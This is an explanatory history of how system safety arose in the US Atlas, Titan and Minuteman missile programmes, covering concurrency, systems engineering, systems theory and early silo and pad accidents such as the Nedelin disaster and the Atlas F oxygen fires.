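# System safety in the intercontinental ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s

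## What were the missiles, and what is system safety?

System safety is the practice of finding and controlling the hazards of a whole system while engineers are designing it, instead of correcting them after accidents. It became a discipline in the late 1950s and the 1960s, in the United States Air Force programmes that produced the country's first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The other armed services and NASA adopted it soon afterwards.

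In 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised the Air Force to speed up Atlas, then the only American ICBM in development. The Air Force gave the job to a new office in California, the Western Development Division, under Brigadier General Bernard Schriever. A year later, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study*, the Division won approval for a second missile, Titan, in case Atlas ran late. Development, testing, production and base construction went on at the same time, an approach known as concurrency. Concurrency was not new, but according to the U.S. Space Force's official history *Ballistic Missiles*, no military programme had ever used it on such a scale.

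### Four missiles and three kinds of propellant

| Missile | Propellant | Basing | On alert | Hazard peculiar to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Liquid oxygen and kerosene | Model D in unprotected launchers above ground, E in partly hardened launchers, F in vertical silos | 1959–1965 | Fire or explosion while crews load or drain liquid oxygen |
| Titan I | Liquid oxygen and kerosene | Underground silo with a lift to the surface | 1962–1965 | A fully fuelled missile riding on a lift (Atlas F shared this one) |
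| Titan II | Storable liquids: a hydrazine mixture and nitrogen tetroxide | Underground silo, with launch from inside it | 1963–1987 | Leaks of poisonous liquids that ignite when they meet |
| Minuteman | Solid | Unmanned underground silo | 1962 to the present | Unwanted ignition of a motor that is always ready to burn |

Liquid oxygen boils at about minus 183 degrees Celsius, so it could not be left in a missile for weeks. Atlas and Titan I crews pumped it aboard shortly before launch, and had to load and drain it for every full rehearsal. Oxygen does not burn by itself, but grease, rubber and clothing burn fiercely in air that contains too much of it, and escaped gas can easily build up in a silo. Senior Airman Reggie Manning, in *Air Force history of ICBM development, safeguarding America*, says the two propellants made the Atlas silos extremely dangerous and hard to maintain. They also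 made the missiles slow to launch. Titan I needed about fifteen minutes from order to launch, including the time to raise the missile on its lift.

Titan II needed neither the pumping nor the lift, because its propellants could stay in the tanks and its engines could start inside the silo. But keeping the missile fuelled meant that the danger, which on Atlas had been greatest in the minutes around fuelling, was now present every day. The fuel was highly toxic and leaked often, as Manning reports, which exposed the people who maintained the missile. The two propellants also catch fire without a spark if both escape into the same space.

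In a solid motor, fuel and oxidiser form a single rubbery mass inside the casing. This propellant needs no pumping and cannot boil off, and the U.S. Space Force credits the solid-fuelled Minuteman with greater simplicity and economy than Titan II. But a crew cannot drain a solid motor when something looks wrong, or shut it off with a valve once it is alight. Safety on the ground therefore depends heavily on keeping unintended ignition signals from reaching the first stage, so with Minuteman the engineers' concern shifted from plumbing to wiring and commands.

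All four missiles gave their operators fewer chances to learn from use than an aircraft does. After a flight, a pilot can report a strange noise and mechanics can look for its source, and thousands of such flights build up a record. A missile flies only once, and until then it stands ready day and night with many of its parts idle. A plug that a technician has put in backwards can go unnoticed for months. Crews can run tests, but a test with real propellant carries much of the danger of a launch. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson notes in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) that the Atlas F missiles that blew up in their silos did so during operational testing.

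### Hazard, accident, reliability and safety

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to an accident under some conditions in its surroundings. For example, oxygen-rich air in a silo is a hazard because a spark could start a fire. An accident, which the military calls a "mishap", is an unplanned event or series of events that kills, injures or sickens people or damages equipment, property or the environment.

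The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) defines safety as freedom from the conditions that can cause such harm, but adds that complete freedom from them is impossible. In practice, then, a system counts as safe when someone with the authority to do so has reviewed the remaining risk and accepted it. The handbook defines system safety as the work of getting the best safety available within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost, over the system's whole life. Combat capability is at the top of its list of goals, which means that a safety engineer on a missile programme argued for safety as one requirement among several and could lose the argument.

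Reliability is the probability that a component or system does its specified job for a stated time under given conditions. It can be calculated for a single valve, but Leveson argues in *An Introduction to System Safety* that safety cannot, because whether the valve is safe depends on what it connects to, what flows through it and who operates it. Safety is in this sense an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and cannot be determined from a single part.

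The lift in one early silo met its specification but was still unsafe. Leveson takes the case from an Air Force manual of 1984. The designers had worked out the lift's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it. They had not considered that a crew might decide not to fire and have to lower the missile, still fuelled, to drain its tanks. The first time a crew tried this, the drive held until the last five feet. Then the missile fell, leaving a hole about 100 feet across in place of a silo 40 feet across. Although the drive failed, this was not an ordinary reliability problem, because engineers measure reliability against a specification, and this one did not cover lowering a fuelled missile. The lift could have raised a hundred missiles without fault and earned an excellent reliability figure that did not reveal the danger.

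Minuteman II is the opposite case. According to Manning, the missile had significant reliability problems because its guidance system used micro-circuits, which were new. A missile whose guidance fails in the silo is unreliable, but it is safe in that state because it harms nobody. A guidance fault in flight would be unsafe, since it could send a warhead to the wrong place. Not everyone would call even the failed missile in the silo safe, because Leveson counts loss of mission among the losses that system safety should prevent.

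Improving one of the two properties can also worsen the other. In Leveson's example, raising a pressure tank's bursting pressure relative to its working pressure makes ruptures less frequent, but a rupture at the higher pressure may do more damage. Similarly, a second ignition circuit in parallel makes a rocket motor more likely to fire on command, but it also gives a stray current a second path to the igniter.

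### Fly-fix-fly

Before the missiles, aircraft builders relied largely on a method that engineers came to call fly-fix-fly. They designed an aircraft as well as they could and flew it until something broke or it crashed. Then they found the cause, corrected it and flew again. Over time, the corrections became part of standards and codes of practice.

Learning from accidents worked best with low, slow aircraft, according to the textbook chapter *The History of System Safety*. Leveson considers it still effective in commercial aviation, where designs change slowly enough for the last accident to be a fair guide to the next. But the method depends on accidents happening first. Between 1952 and 1966 the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them, including 3,822 pilots. Leveson, who gives these figures, adds that the Air Force blamed most of the accidents on the pilots and that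 many flight engineers in industry did not believe it. The cause mattered to the engineers because, if the pilot was at fault, the remedy was better pilots rather than a change to the design.

The liquid-fuelled missiles that blew up had no pilot aboard, so pilot error could not explain the accidents. The missiles also lacked nearly everything that had made fly-fix-fly tolerable for aircraft. There were few flights to learn from, and the designs were new. Under concurrency, the Air Force was building bases before it had finished testing the missiles they would house, so a flaw found in one silo was probably present in dozens of others. Most importantly, fly-fix-fly relied on an accident to show what needed fixing, and with a nuclear warhead even one accident might be intolerable.

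Even accidents that caused no nuclear explosion exposed flaws that were expensive to fix. According to Leveson, investigators of the early silo losses found so many deficiencies that the Air Force retired the weapon system and hurried Minuteman into service instead of paying for the changes. The deficiencies were probably not the only reason. The U.S. Space Force describes the retired missiles as older, less efficient and less economical than their successors, which would have been true even without the accidents. Still, the cost of correcting a flaw at every completed site was a good reason to look for flaws during design.

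The Air Force Safety Agency uses the term "unidentified risk" for risk that nobody has yet found. Fly-fix-fly relies on accidents to reveal such risk, and some of it never comes to light. System safety is an attempt to find more of it by analysis, but the temptation to return to fly-fix-fly is strong. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket put a military communications satellite into a useless orbit, at a cost of more than $1.2 billion for satellite and launcher. Leveson writes that the programme's risk analysis had considered only problems from earlier launches. A software constant that helped cause the loss had been rated low risk because it had never given trouble before.

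### What aviation had already worked out

Some aircraft engineers had been arguing against fly-fix-fly since the end of the Second World War. In January 1946 Amos L. Wood read a paper to the Institute of Aeronautical Sciences in New York on how an aircraft manufacturer should organise a safety programme. *The Maturing of Safety Into an Engineering Discipline* (Wickham and Moore, 1968) lists the paper as unpublished, but the Air Force Safety Agency quotes its main points. Wood wanted continuous attention to safety in design, analysis before accidents as well as after them, and designs that gave people fewer chances to make mistakes.

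William I. Stieglitz cited Wood and went further in "Engineering for Safety", a talk of September 1946 that the Institute printed in February 1948. He argued that engineers must build safety into an aircraft just as they build in performance and stability. He wanted each manufacturer to have a safety group with the same standing as its stress or aerodynamics group, because no ordinary designer could keep up with the whole subject. He also saw that his case had a weak point, because when an accident does not occur, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented it. The Air Force Safety Agency was still conceding this more than fifty years later.

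According to its own *Partners and Programs*, the Flight Safety Foundation, led by Jerome Lederer from 1947, ran the first formal course in aircraft accident investigation and circulated reports of mechanical malfunctions. The Air Force opened a Directorate of Flight Safety Research in California in 1950, and from 1954 the Directorate brought industry specialists together for conferences on aircraft subsystems. These raised the professional standard, but Leveson faults them for not treating safety as a problem of the whole system. At a Flight Safety Foundation seminar in 1954, the aviation safety engineer C. O. Miller gave a paper on applying the lessons of accident investigations to design "Through a Systems Safety Concept". This may have been the first use of the term.

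By January 1956 the argument had reached the trade press. An article in Aviation Week (1956) said that design engineers had two-thirds of the task of preventing aircraft accidents and that operating staff could at best cut accidents by a third. The article is better evidence of what aviation engineers had come to believe than of what caused crashes, because the Air Force Safety Agency attributed about two-thirds of mishaps in a later period to operations, though it acknowledged that poor design for human use lay behind some of those.

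Accounts differ on where system safety began. The Air Force Safety Agency describes a grass-roots movement that started in the 1940s among engineers who were tired of fly-fix-fly, relying heavily on a 1966 text by Miller, who had been part of that movement. Leveson acknowledges the aviation pioneers but says system safety itself began in the ballistic missile programmes. The evidence suggests that both contributed. Aviation supplied the ideas of designing safety in and assigning it to specialists, and the missile programmes later backed those ideas with contracts and an office. But aviation could not supply a developed method for finding the hazards of a machine with almost no accident record. Many of those hazards lay where one company's equipment met another's.

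The first missile programmes did not apply even the existing ideas about safety. Stieglitz had argued for a separate safety group eight years before Schriever opened his office, but on Atlas and Titan no one was specifically responsible for safety. Each designer, manager and engineer looked after it in his own part, as was usual at the time, and many problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed until it was too late.

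### A timeline, 1954 to 1969

Most of these dates come from the U.S. Space Force and the Air Force Safety Agency. The date for the professional society comes from the International System Safety Society, and the date for the 1966 directive comes from Leveson. The Air Force Safety Agency gives both April 1960 and April 1962 for the first missile safety specification, but the specification's number, 62-41, fits the later year. The agency dates the 1969 standard to July, while Leveson dates it to June.

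- 1954: The von Neumann committee recommends a faster Atlas programme. Schriever takes command of the Western Development Division in August. Miller presents his "systems safety" paper.
- 1955: The Air Force approves Titan as a hedge against delay in Atlas.
- 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik on 4 October, and money for American missiles increases sharply. Atlas makes its first successful flight on 17 December.
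- 1958: Engineers on the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned space glider with a crew, undertake the first quantitative system safety analysis.
- 1959: The Air Force declares Atlas operational in September.
- 1960: The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Division opens a system safety office in July.
- 1962: Titan I becomes operational. The Air Force issues its first system safety specification for missiles, and in the autumn the director of the Minuteman programme makes system safety something that contractors must deliver. The first Minutemen pass to the Strategic Air Command in December.
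- 1963: Titan II becomes operational between June and December. Roger Lockwood founds the Aerospace System Safety Society in December.
- 1965: The Air Force completes the retirement of Atlas and Titan I.
- 1966: The Department of Defense requires a system safety programme in all development and modification contracts.
- 1969: The Department of Defense publishes MIL-STD-882, a system safety standard for all the services.

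## How was a missile designed as one system, and did its engineers use systems theory?

No one on Atlas or Titan was specifically responsible for safety, but the Air Force made one company, Ramo-Wooldridge, responsible for getting the parts of each missile to work together. Ramo-Wooldridge practised what engineers were starting to call systems engineering, the design of many parts and their connections as one product with common requirements. System safety later developed as a branch of systems engineering. Leveson traces both to systems theory, the study of wholes whose behaviour depends on interaction, feedback and control as well as on their parts. Historians of the missile programmes describe more practical origins.

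### Schriever's organisation

The hydrogen bomb made the ICBM practical. In 1951 the Air Force asked the aircraft maker Convair whether a missile could carry an 8,000-pound warhead and land within 1,500 feet of its target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005), Convair thought so, but the missile might have to be 160 feet long, with five or six engines. After the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, scientists advised that a warhead of as little as 1,500 pounds could explode with the force of a million tons of TNT. The Air Force cut the specified warhead to 3,000 pounds and later accepted a miss of two to three miles. Convair's missile, Atlas, shrank to 75 feet and three engines. In *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, Gainor (2011) argues that the Air Force waited until March 1954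 to give the ICBM high priority more because early atomic bombs were weak and long-range missiles were technically difficult than because of any attachment to bombers.

Trevor Gardner, the Air Force Secretary's special assistant for research and development, had set up the von Neumann committee to advise on the question. Much of its advice concerned management. J. S. Butz, in *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering* (1964), reports that the committee thought engineers could handle accuracy, warhead weight and re-entry into the atmosphere, but warned that the Air Force must fix its objectives clearly and not keep starting and stopping the design teams.

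Schriever therefore worked outside the usual channels. He reported directly to the Secretary of the Air Force and could take an urgent problem as far as the President. The historian Stephen B. Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*, writes that Schriever first took the Manhattan Project as his guide. That project had built the atomic bomb with teams from many disciplines organised around the end product. Schriever later developed his own methods.

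The most contentious of these was his use of Ramo-Wooldridge, a young company founded by Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge. It provided the programme's systems engineering and technical direction, and its missile division later became Space Technology Laboratories. Other companies built the hardware as associate contractors, each with its own Air Force contract for one part of the missile. For example, Convair made the body of Atlas and Rocketdyne made the engines. A manufacturer used to running its own aircraft projects now had to take technical direction from another company. According to Butz, Schriever's office and Ramo-Wooldridge took over many decisions that manufacturers had traditionally made, and people were still arguing about it in 1964.

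### From a requirement to a finished missile

Johnson argues that the Air Force and its contractors assembled systems engineering and its surrounding management from techniques they had developed for separate problems in the 1950s and early 1960s. Textbooks present the result as a logical sequence of phases, which is still a useful guide to what the engineers did. Vibration, one of the first problems to need systems engineering, shows how the steps connect.

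A rocket engine shakes a missile violently and almost at random over a very wide range of frequencies, whereas a propeller shakes an aircraft at a few predictable ones. The shaking broke structural joints and electrical connections and made it hard to use vacuum tubes, radio receivers and guidance equipment in flight. Propulsion engineers could reduce the vibration but not eliminate it, so structural and electrical engineers had to design for what remained.

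The work began with requirements. Some, such as range and warhead weight, came from the missile's purpose, and others came from the conditions it would meet. Butz says engineers studied these conditions thoroughly before they started the design, and also studied how the missile itself would affect them. This second study mattered for vibration because the missile's engine produced most of the vibration that its guidance equipment had to survive.

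The systems engineers then had to divide the requirements among the parts, because a pump manufacturer could do little with a requirement for a whole missile. The turbopump, which forces propellant into the engine, had its own vibration limit, and parts elsewhere had to withstand a specified amount of shaking. Engineers also had to allocate resources that several parts shared. The radio link that sent measurements to the ground during a test flight had limited capacity, so they decided beforehand whose measurements it would carry.

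Parts that each met their specifications could still fail when connected. The physicist Ivan Getting had found this during the Second World War while developing a system to aim naval guns by radar at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Because of electrical noise, the radar and the gun director behaved differently when connected than they did alone. Getting concluded that engineers should write each unit's specification "with full consideration of the features and capabilities of the other".

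Missiles had many such interfaces. One was the separation of a spent lower stage from the stage above. Electrical signals had to fire the explosive charges that parted the stages and open the fuel valves of the upper engine in exactly the right order. Some designs drew their electrical power from the engines' turbopumps. As Johnson explains, a timing mistake could then cut off power to the device issuing the signals, after which the stages might collide or fail to part, or the upper engine might explode. An inspector could approve the valves, charges and pumps individually without finding the mistake.

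Technicians first tested individual electronic parts, then shook assembled components on vibration tables, and shook the entire vehicle if they could. Some vibrations, such as those from fuel sloshing in half-empty tanks, appeared only in flight. The military allowed only certain methods of soldering and fastening. It also required trained quality inspectors to witness and record the work, and gave them their own reporting channels so that neither contractors nor officials could easily pressure them.

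The last task was to control changes. In Butz's example, a turbopump vibrates more than its specification allows, and correcting for this could force major changes in the engine, the structure, the auxiliary systems and even the nuclear warhead. Under change control, engineers agree on a version of the design, then check how any proposed change would affect everything else before anyone makes it. In the standard sequence Johnson describes, control covers the interfaces first, then the subsystems, and during manufacturing the procedures as well. A designer can therefore keep improving the inside of a pump for some time after losing the freedom to change how it connects to the engine.

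Schriever's original plan did not include change control, which Johnson describes as a response to failure. In a passage from his later book *The Secret of Apollo*, reprinted by NASA (2013), he writes that investigations of technical problems led to change control, system testing and quality inspection. He gives these methods much of the credit for better rockets. Between 40 and 60 per cent of early missile launches failed, whereas launch vehicles derived from those missiles now fail 5 to 10 per cent of the time. Decades of practice with the same basic designs must account for part of the improvement, and the figures cover launches rather than safety on the ground.

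### How concurrency saved time

Schriever's office used systems engineering and concurrency together, so the two are easy to confuse. Systems engineering determined how the parts would fit together, while concurrency meant working on all of them at the same time. Most subsystems had to be ready for a particular test missile on a date that was sometimes years away, and the bases, ground equipment and crews had their own deadlines.

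The Air Force met its main deadline. The von Neumann committee had expected an operational ICBM six to eight years after design work started, and Butz puts the time for the first Atlas squadron at little more than five years. Concurrency does not fully explain this speed, because Atlas had a head start. Its engines came from Navaho, an earlier cruise missile project, and Convair had kept working on its own missile with company money after the government lost interest.

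Johnson attributes the appeal of concurrency to the threat that officers saw in the Soviet Union. Managers who worried more about cost preferred phased planning, in which each stage must be finished before the next is funded. In a newsgroup post on concurrent engineering, Leveson (1992) writes that the planners expected many modifications and refits but thought the time saved was worth the extra money. Schwiebert, the historian of the Air Force Systems Command, put the cost of the ballistic missiles at about $17 billion over ten years.

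Test failures came late. The fifth Atlas in a row exploded at Cape Canaveral six months before the missile was due to become operational. Under concurrency, the Air Force had to correct the design, the missiles on the production line and the launch sites together, whereas working in sequence would have let it correct the missile before starting on the sites. As a result, some silos received equipment that engineers had not finished correcting, and explosions in the silos later exposed some of the remaining flaws.

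Writers judge concurrency by different results. Butz, writing in an anniversary issue of the Air Force Association's magazine, cites as proof of its success that the missiles arrived early and performed better than anyone had predicted. Leveson judges it by what happened to the missiles afterwards. The Air Force historian Richard Hallion, in his foreword to Johnson's book, says that the programme avoided red tape but also lost some necessary checks and balances, which led to failed flight tests and cost overruns.

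The record of Atlas is a poor guide to what systems engineering could do. All the Air Force's ballistic missiles used concurrency, but Butz notes that they had different amounts of systems engineering. The Atlas engines and some other systems were nearly final before engineers designed the three-engine missile around them, which left less freedom to design it as a whole. Butz considers only Titan and Minuteman truly representative of the new method. Leveson's account is compatible with this, since she attributes the success of the later missiles to better systems engineering and more analysis at the start.

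### The ideas of systems theory

Systems theory dates from the 1930s and 1940s. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, names Norbert Wiener and Ludwig von Bertalanffy as its main founders. Wiener, a mathematician, applied its ideas to control and communications, and Bertalanffy developed similar ones for biology. Bertalanffy also proposed that such ideas from different fields could form one general theory of systems.

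Systems theory was a reaction to the usual scientific method of taking a thing apart and studying the pieces. That method works when each piece behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole, and the pieces fit together simply. It has served physics very well. Statistics can handle systems such as a gas, which has too many molecules to follow individually but whose behaviour is random enough for averages to describe. Neither method suits living things and many modern machines. They have what systems theorists call organised complexity, meaning too many interactions to study piece by piece and too much structure for averages to describe.

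Systems theory is based on two pairs of ideas, the first of which is emergence and hierarchy. An apple's shape depends on its cells, but "shape" in this sense has no meaning for a single cell. Theorists describe a complex system as a hierarchy of levels, each with emergent properties that do not exist on the level below. Each level also limits what the one below it can do. In Leveson's account, safety is an emergent property that lasts only as long as such limits hold.

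The second pair is communication and control. A controller needs a goal, a means of acting, a way of observing the result and a model of how the controlled thing behaves. A missile's guidance system has all four. Its goal is to follow a planned path, it acts by swivelling the engines, and its instruments measure the missile's motion. Its model has to allow for a centre of gravity that moves as the tanks empty. The measurements return to the controller as feedback, which it uses to correct its next action.

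Control can fail even when every component works, for instance because feedback arrives too late or the controller's model is wrong. Leveson's example of a wrong model is the *Mars Polar Lander*, whose software interpreted sensor noise as a landing and shut off the engines during the descent. She later built her accident model, STAMP, on this view of safety as a control problem.

### What the missile engineers drew on

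These ideas fit missile engineering well, but that alone does not show that the engineers learned them from the theorists. Leveson does link the two. She writes that the emerging theory of systems, together with other historical forces, led to systems engineering after the war, and that the ICBM programmes provided much of the impetus. In her account, system safety began at the same time and for the same reasons.

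Johnson traces the origins of systems engineering to practical work in three places. In the 1920s and 1930s, makers of office machines had to connect tabulators to card sorters and printers. At the telephone company AT&T, Bell Laboratories designed equipment that a separate company, Western Electric, manufactured, so the engineers developed formal documents to make sure they understood one another. At the Radiation Laboratory, Getting created the role of a system integrator, who checked designs, attended tests and passed information between the companies, but neither made nor used the equipment. Ramo-Wooldridge later had much the same role.

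The missile programmes also had a precedent in operations research, the mathematical study of how people and equipment work together in military operations. British scientists had used it early in the Second World War to make air defence more efficient by analysing how radar worked with the rest of the system. After the war, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, extended it to weapons that did not yet exist.

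Some of the ways these sources reached the Air Force are documented. Ivan Getting sat on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board and was for a time Schriever's superior. G. W. Gilman, a Bell Laboratories engineer, began teaching systems engineering informally at MIT in 1950. In 1952 MIT started a course in weapons systems engineering, and 118 Air Force officers had graduated from it by 1958.

Such people were in demand because weapons were becoming more complex. Johnson quotes an estimate from the Operations Research Office at Johns Hopkins University that a fighter aircraft took 17,000 hours of engineering in 1940 and 1,400,000 in 1955. Nobody could master every discipline involved, so organisations needed generalists who could work with all the specialists. The table compares the theorists' ideas with what these generalists did and with the practical origins or precedents that Johnson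 describes.

| Idea in systems theory | Counterpart in the missile programmes | Practical origin or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Specifications that allow for how units behave together | Getting's work on radar and naval guns |
| Hierarchy | One organisation directing many contractors | The Manhattan Project |
| Communication | Formal documents at the interfaces | Bell Laboratories and Western Electric |
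| Feedback | Radioed measurements from test flights | The need to study missiles that never came back |
| Control | Review of design changes | Failures of early missiles |

The historian Thomas P. Hughes gives Atlas a larger role in the development of systems engineering. According to the summary by Penguin Random House, the publisher of his *Rescuing Prometheus*, Atlas was so complicated that its builders had to develop systems engineering to complete it. This is hard to reconcile with Johnson's account, which dates the origins of systems engineering earlier, or with Butz's remark that Atlas had less of it than its successors, unless Hughes means that Atlas turned scattered practices into a recognised way of managing a project. Hughes does not present Ramo and Schriever as followers of a theory. Ng (2005), in a response paper on the book, writes that Hughes portrays them as men whose backgrounds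 and experience led them to think in systems, whether or not they were aware of it.

### Influence and interpretation

There is little evidence that the theorists directly influenced the missile engineers. Where Leveson makes her claim, she cites no missile engineer who worked from Bertalanffy or Wiener. Much of her account of the theory comes from books by Peter Checkland and Gerald Weinberg, published in 1981 and 1975, long after the first Minuteman went on alert. Johnson writes that operations research and systems engineering had no new theoretical content when universities began to teach them. Leveson concedes that many elements of systems engineering can be seen as merely good engineering, and that it changed the emphasis of engineering more than its content.

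She also writes that system safety needs "a new theoretical underpinning" and that systems theory can supply it. If the missile engineers had already built the discipline on that theory, it is not obvious why she calls the underpinning new. She would probably answer that engineers later forgot it, because she says reliability engineering and other mainstream practices displaced many of the early ideas.

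Wiener is a more plausible influence than Bertalanffy. A missile needs automatic control, which was Wiener's subject, and control engineers of the 1950s had almost certainly heard of him. But engineers had built feedback devices long before he wrote about them in general terms. Wiener and Getting had both spent the war on the problem of hitting moving targets, and Wiener developed some of his ideas while working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. Any resemblance between their ideas may come from that common problem, without either having learned from the other.

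Leveson's reading is stronger if "foundation" means an explanation of why the practice works. Builders put up sound arches for centuries before anyone could calculate the forces in them, yet mechanics explains why those arches stand. Similarly, systems theory explains why Getting had to test the radar and the gun director together, and why a change to a turbopump could affect even the warhead. Engineers can also use the theory to apply the same lesson to machines that are otherwise unlike missiles. All this is true whether or not Ramo had read Bertalanffy. But the historical claim that the theory gave rise to the practice has not been proven, and more evidence supports Johnson's account, in which engineers drew on telephones, radar and their own failures.

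The connection between systems engineering and system safety is much better established. Leveson notes that the Defense Department's standard MIL-STD-882 defines system safety as a part of systems engineering. Gordon wrote in *Engineering Safety into Missile-Space Systems* (1964) that the need for a comprehensive approach to safety, covered by contract from design through to operation, had become apparent from "costly missile mishap experience".

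## What went wrong in the early missiles and silos?

By mid-1964, the US Air Force had lost at least six intercontinental missiles to explosions in their silos. The explosions apparently killed nobody. In August 1965, a fire in another silo, near Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 workmen but left the missile undamaged. A Soviet missile accident in October 1960 had killed more people than the Searcy fire.

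Searcy is the best documented of the American accidents, because summaries of the investigators' findings are public. The causes of the others are less well established than their dates. Much of what engineers repeat about them comes from a handbook that the Air Force's Space Division published in 1984, about twenty years after the events. The handbook was meant to teach the managers who buy weapons, and the passage that Leveson reprints from it gives no dates, places or missile names.

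### A Soviet missile on its pad, October 1960

On 24 October 1960, engineers at the Tyuratam test range in Soviet Kazakhstan were preparing the R-16, a two-stage ICBM, for its first flight. Like Titan II, the R-16 used storable propellants that ignite when they meet. After filling the tanks, the crew found leaks and electrical faults. Draining the missile before repairing it would have been safer, but the propellants were corrosive and a drained missile would have needed a long overhaul. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted an early launch, so he had technicians repair the missile with its tanks full. He sat near the pad while they worked.

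About half an hour before the planned launch, technicians reset a sequencer, a device that sends commands in a fixed order. As it returned to its starting position, it passed through the setting that started the second-stage engine. That signal would have had no effect earlier in the preparations, but the crew had since connected the batteries and opened the way for propellant to reach the engine. The engine lit and burned into the full tanks of the first stage below. The explosion killed Nedelin and many of the people around the missile. Published counts range from fewer than eighty dead to well over a hundred, partly because the Soviet government hid the accident for almost thirty years and announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash.

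The design let a single device start an engine on the ground, with nothing independent to block it. A switch that kept the upper engine disconnected until the lower stage had separated would have prevented the accident, and engineers in 1960 knew how to build one. This particular sequence of events is easier to foresee in hindsight, but everyone knew at the time that the propellants were dangerous, and keeping people away from the fuelled missile would only have taken time. Because of Soviet secrecy, American engineers, who would soon worry about unwanted commands on Minuteman, could learn almost nothing from the accident.

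### The Titan I lift, December 1960

Less than six weeks later, on 3 December 1960, the Air Force lost a Titan I and its silo at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. A crew at the base's test facility had filled the missile's tanks in a rehearsal that was meant to stop short of a launch. They were lowering the missile back into the silo when the lift failed. The missile fell and exploded, but nobody died. Visitors have since photographed the control centre, which the caption to *Spiral Exit* on Flickr calls an "exploded hulk".

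This is very probably the accident behind the handbook's story of a lift whose designers had balanced it only for raising a fuelled missile. The story is probably not about one of the four Atlas F losses, although Leveson quotes it just after mentioning them and Atlas F also used a lift. The handbook describes the first attempt to lower a fuelled missile. The Atlas F silos exploded in 1963 and 1964, and the Air Force is unlikely to have waited that long to try it.

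The designers' omission makes more sense given how they expected crews to use the lift. According to the Warren Museum, a crew pumped 200,000 pounds of propellant into a Titan I before the lift raised it to the surface. In a real launch, the lift carried that load up and came down without the missile. The machinery had to hold back the full weight on the way down only in a rehearsal or a cancelled launch.

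Atlas crews already loaded and drained their missiles in rehearsals, so Titan's designers had reason to expect Titan crews to do the same. Listing every operation a crew might perform, including cancelling a launch, would have taken almost no effort. A trial with ballast instead of propellant would have exposed the drive's weakness without an explosion. A stronger drive would have cost more, but installing it during construction would have been far cheaper than replacing the original afterwards. The Air Force was already short of time. Five months after the accident, Major General Thomas Gerrity told a House of Representatives hearing (*Missile Procurement, Air Force*, 1961) that he planned to have the first Titan squadron operational that August.

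### Liquid oxygen in the Atlas F silos, 1963 and 1964

Four Atlas F silos blew up, all within a year and all while crews were practising how to load propellant. Three were near Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico and exploded on 1 June 1963, 13 February 1964 and 9 March 1964. The fourth, near Altus Air Force Base in Oklahoma, exploded on 14 May 1964. Leveson puts the Atlas F fleet at 71 missiles, so the Air Force lost about one in eighteen of them in these explosions.

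In these exercises, crews pumped liquid oxygen through pipes and valves in a closed shaft that also contained kerosene, hydraulic oil and electrical equipment. An oxygen leak and a spark were enough to start a fire. The original source of the leak or spark at each site is less clear.

In one accident described in the handbook, the people in charge continued an operational test against the safety engineer's advice, although the air in the silo contained so much oxygen that a catastrophe seemed imminent. The fire that followed destroyed the missile and badly damaged the silo. This could have been any of the four Atlas F losses, or the accident near Chico, California, on 24 May 1962, when explosions during a contractor's checks wrecked a Titan I and damaged its silo. Investigators at Chico blamed a blocked vent and a blocked valve, which the handbook does not mention, so its account cannot be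 firmly matched to that accident.

This accident has the strongest evidence of any that somebody knew beforehand how to prevent it. Someone had noticed the oxygen, the safety engineer had advised stopping, and stopping would only have delayed the test. But the engineer apparently had no authority to stop it, and no rule ended a test automatically once oxygen passed a set level. The handbook's account, however, was written with hindsight. To judge how convincing the warning was at the time, one would need to know how often a safety engineer had asked for a halt, been overruled, and then seen the test finish without trouble.

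By the time of this test, somebody had specific responsibility for safety but could only give advice. Leveson's statement that nobody on Atlas and Titan had that responsibility is therefore true only of the 1950s, when contractors were designing the missiles.

The most thorough remedy was to keep liquid oxygen out of silos, as Titan II did. Gerrity told the House committee in May 1961 that the first tests of Titan II's engines were encouraging, but he also expected contractors to finish building all the Atlas F silos that year, well before the first of them exploded. By 1963 the Air Force could still improve ventilation, install oxygen detectors and hold fewer full rehearsals, but it probably could not afford a new propellant for missiles it already had. Crews might also have practised with liquid nitrogen, which is about as cold as liquid oxygen and does not feed a fire, though this suggestion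 comes with hindsight and such rehearsals would not have tested everything.

Gerrity's forecast of launcher deliveries, which the public version of the hearing left out, explains some of the pressure to keep going. He expected about one launcher a week towards the end of 1961, one a day towards the end of 1962 and two a day in 1963. At one a day, a month spent correcting a design meant about thirty more launchers to correct. Air Force and industry staff also complained at about this time that too little information about design problems was reaching the engineers who could use it.

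### A falling door, reversed gyros and reversed plugs

In another of the handbook's accidents, a 120-ton door fell and killed five people after a single-point failure in a hydraulic system, meaning that one part failed and had no backup. The door cannot have come from a Titan II silo, whose door weighed 750 tons and moved sideways on rails (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2015). A Titan I or Atlas F silo is more likely, because both types had pairs of doors that swung upwards.

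The caption on Flickr quotes a mailing-list message about an accident with doors of this kind. According to the message, a worker began to bleed fluid from the hydraulic system before both doors had fully opened, and one of them fell on several people. The message does not date the accident, and it may not be the one in the handbook. If it is, the two accounts disagree about what caused the deaths. The handbook attributes them to a system in which one failure could drop a door, and the message attributes them to a worker's timing. A mechanical prop under each raised door would have guarded against either. Such props were simple and cheap, and people who worked under heavy raised loads had long used them.

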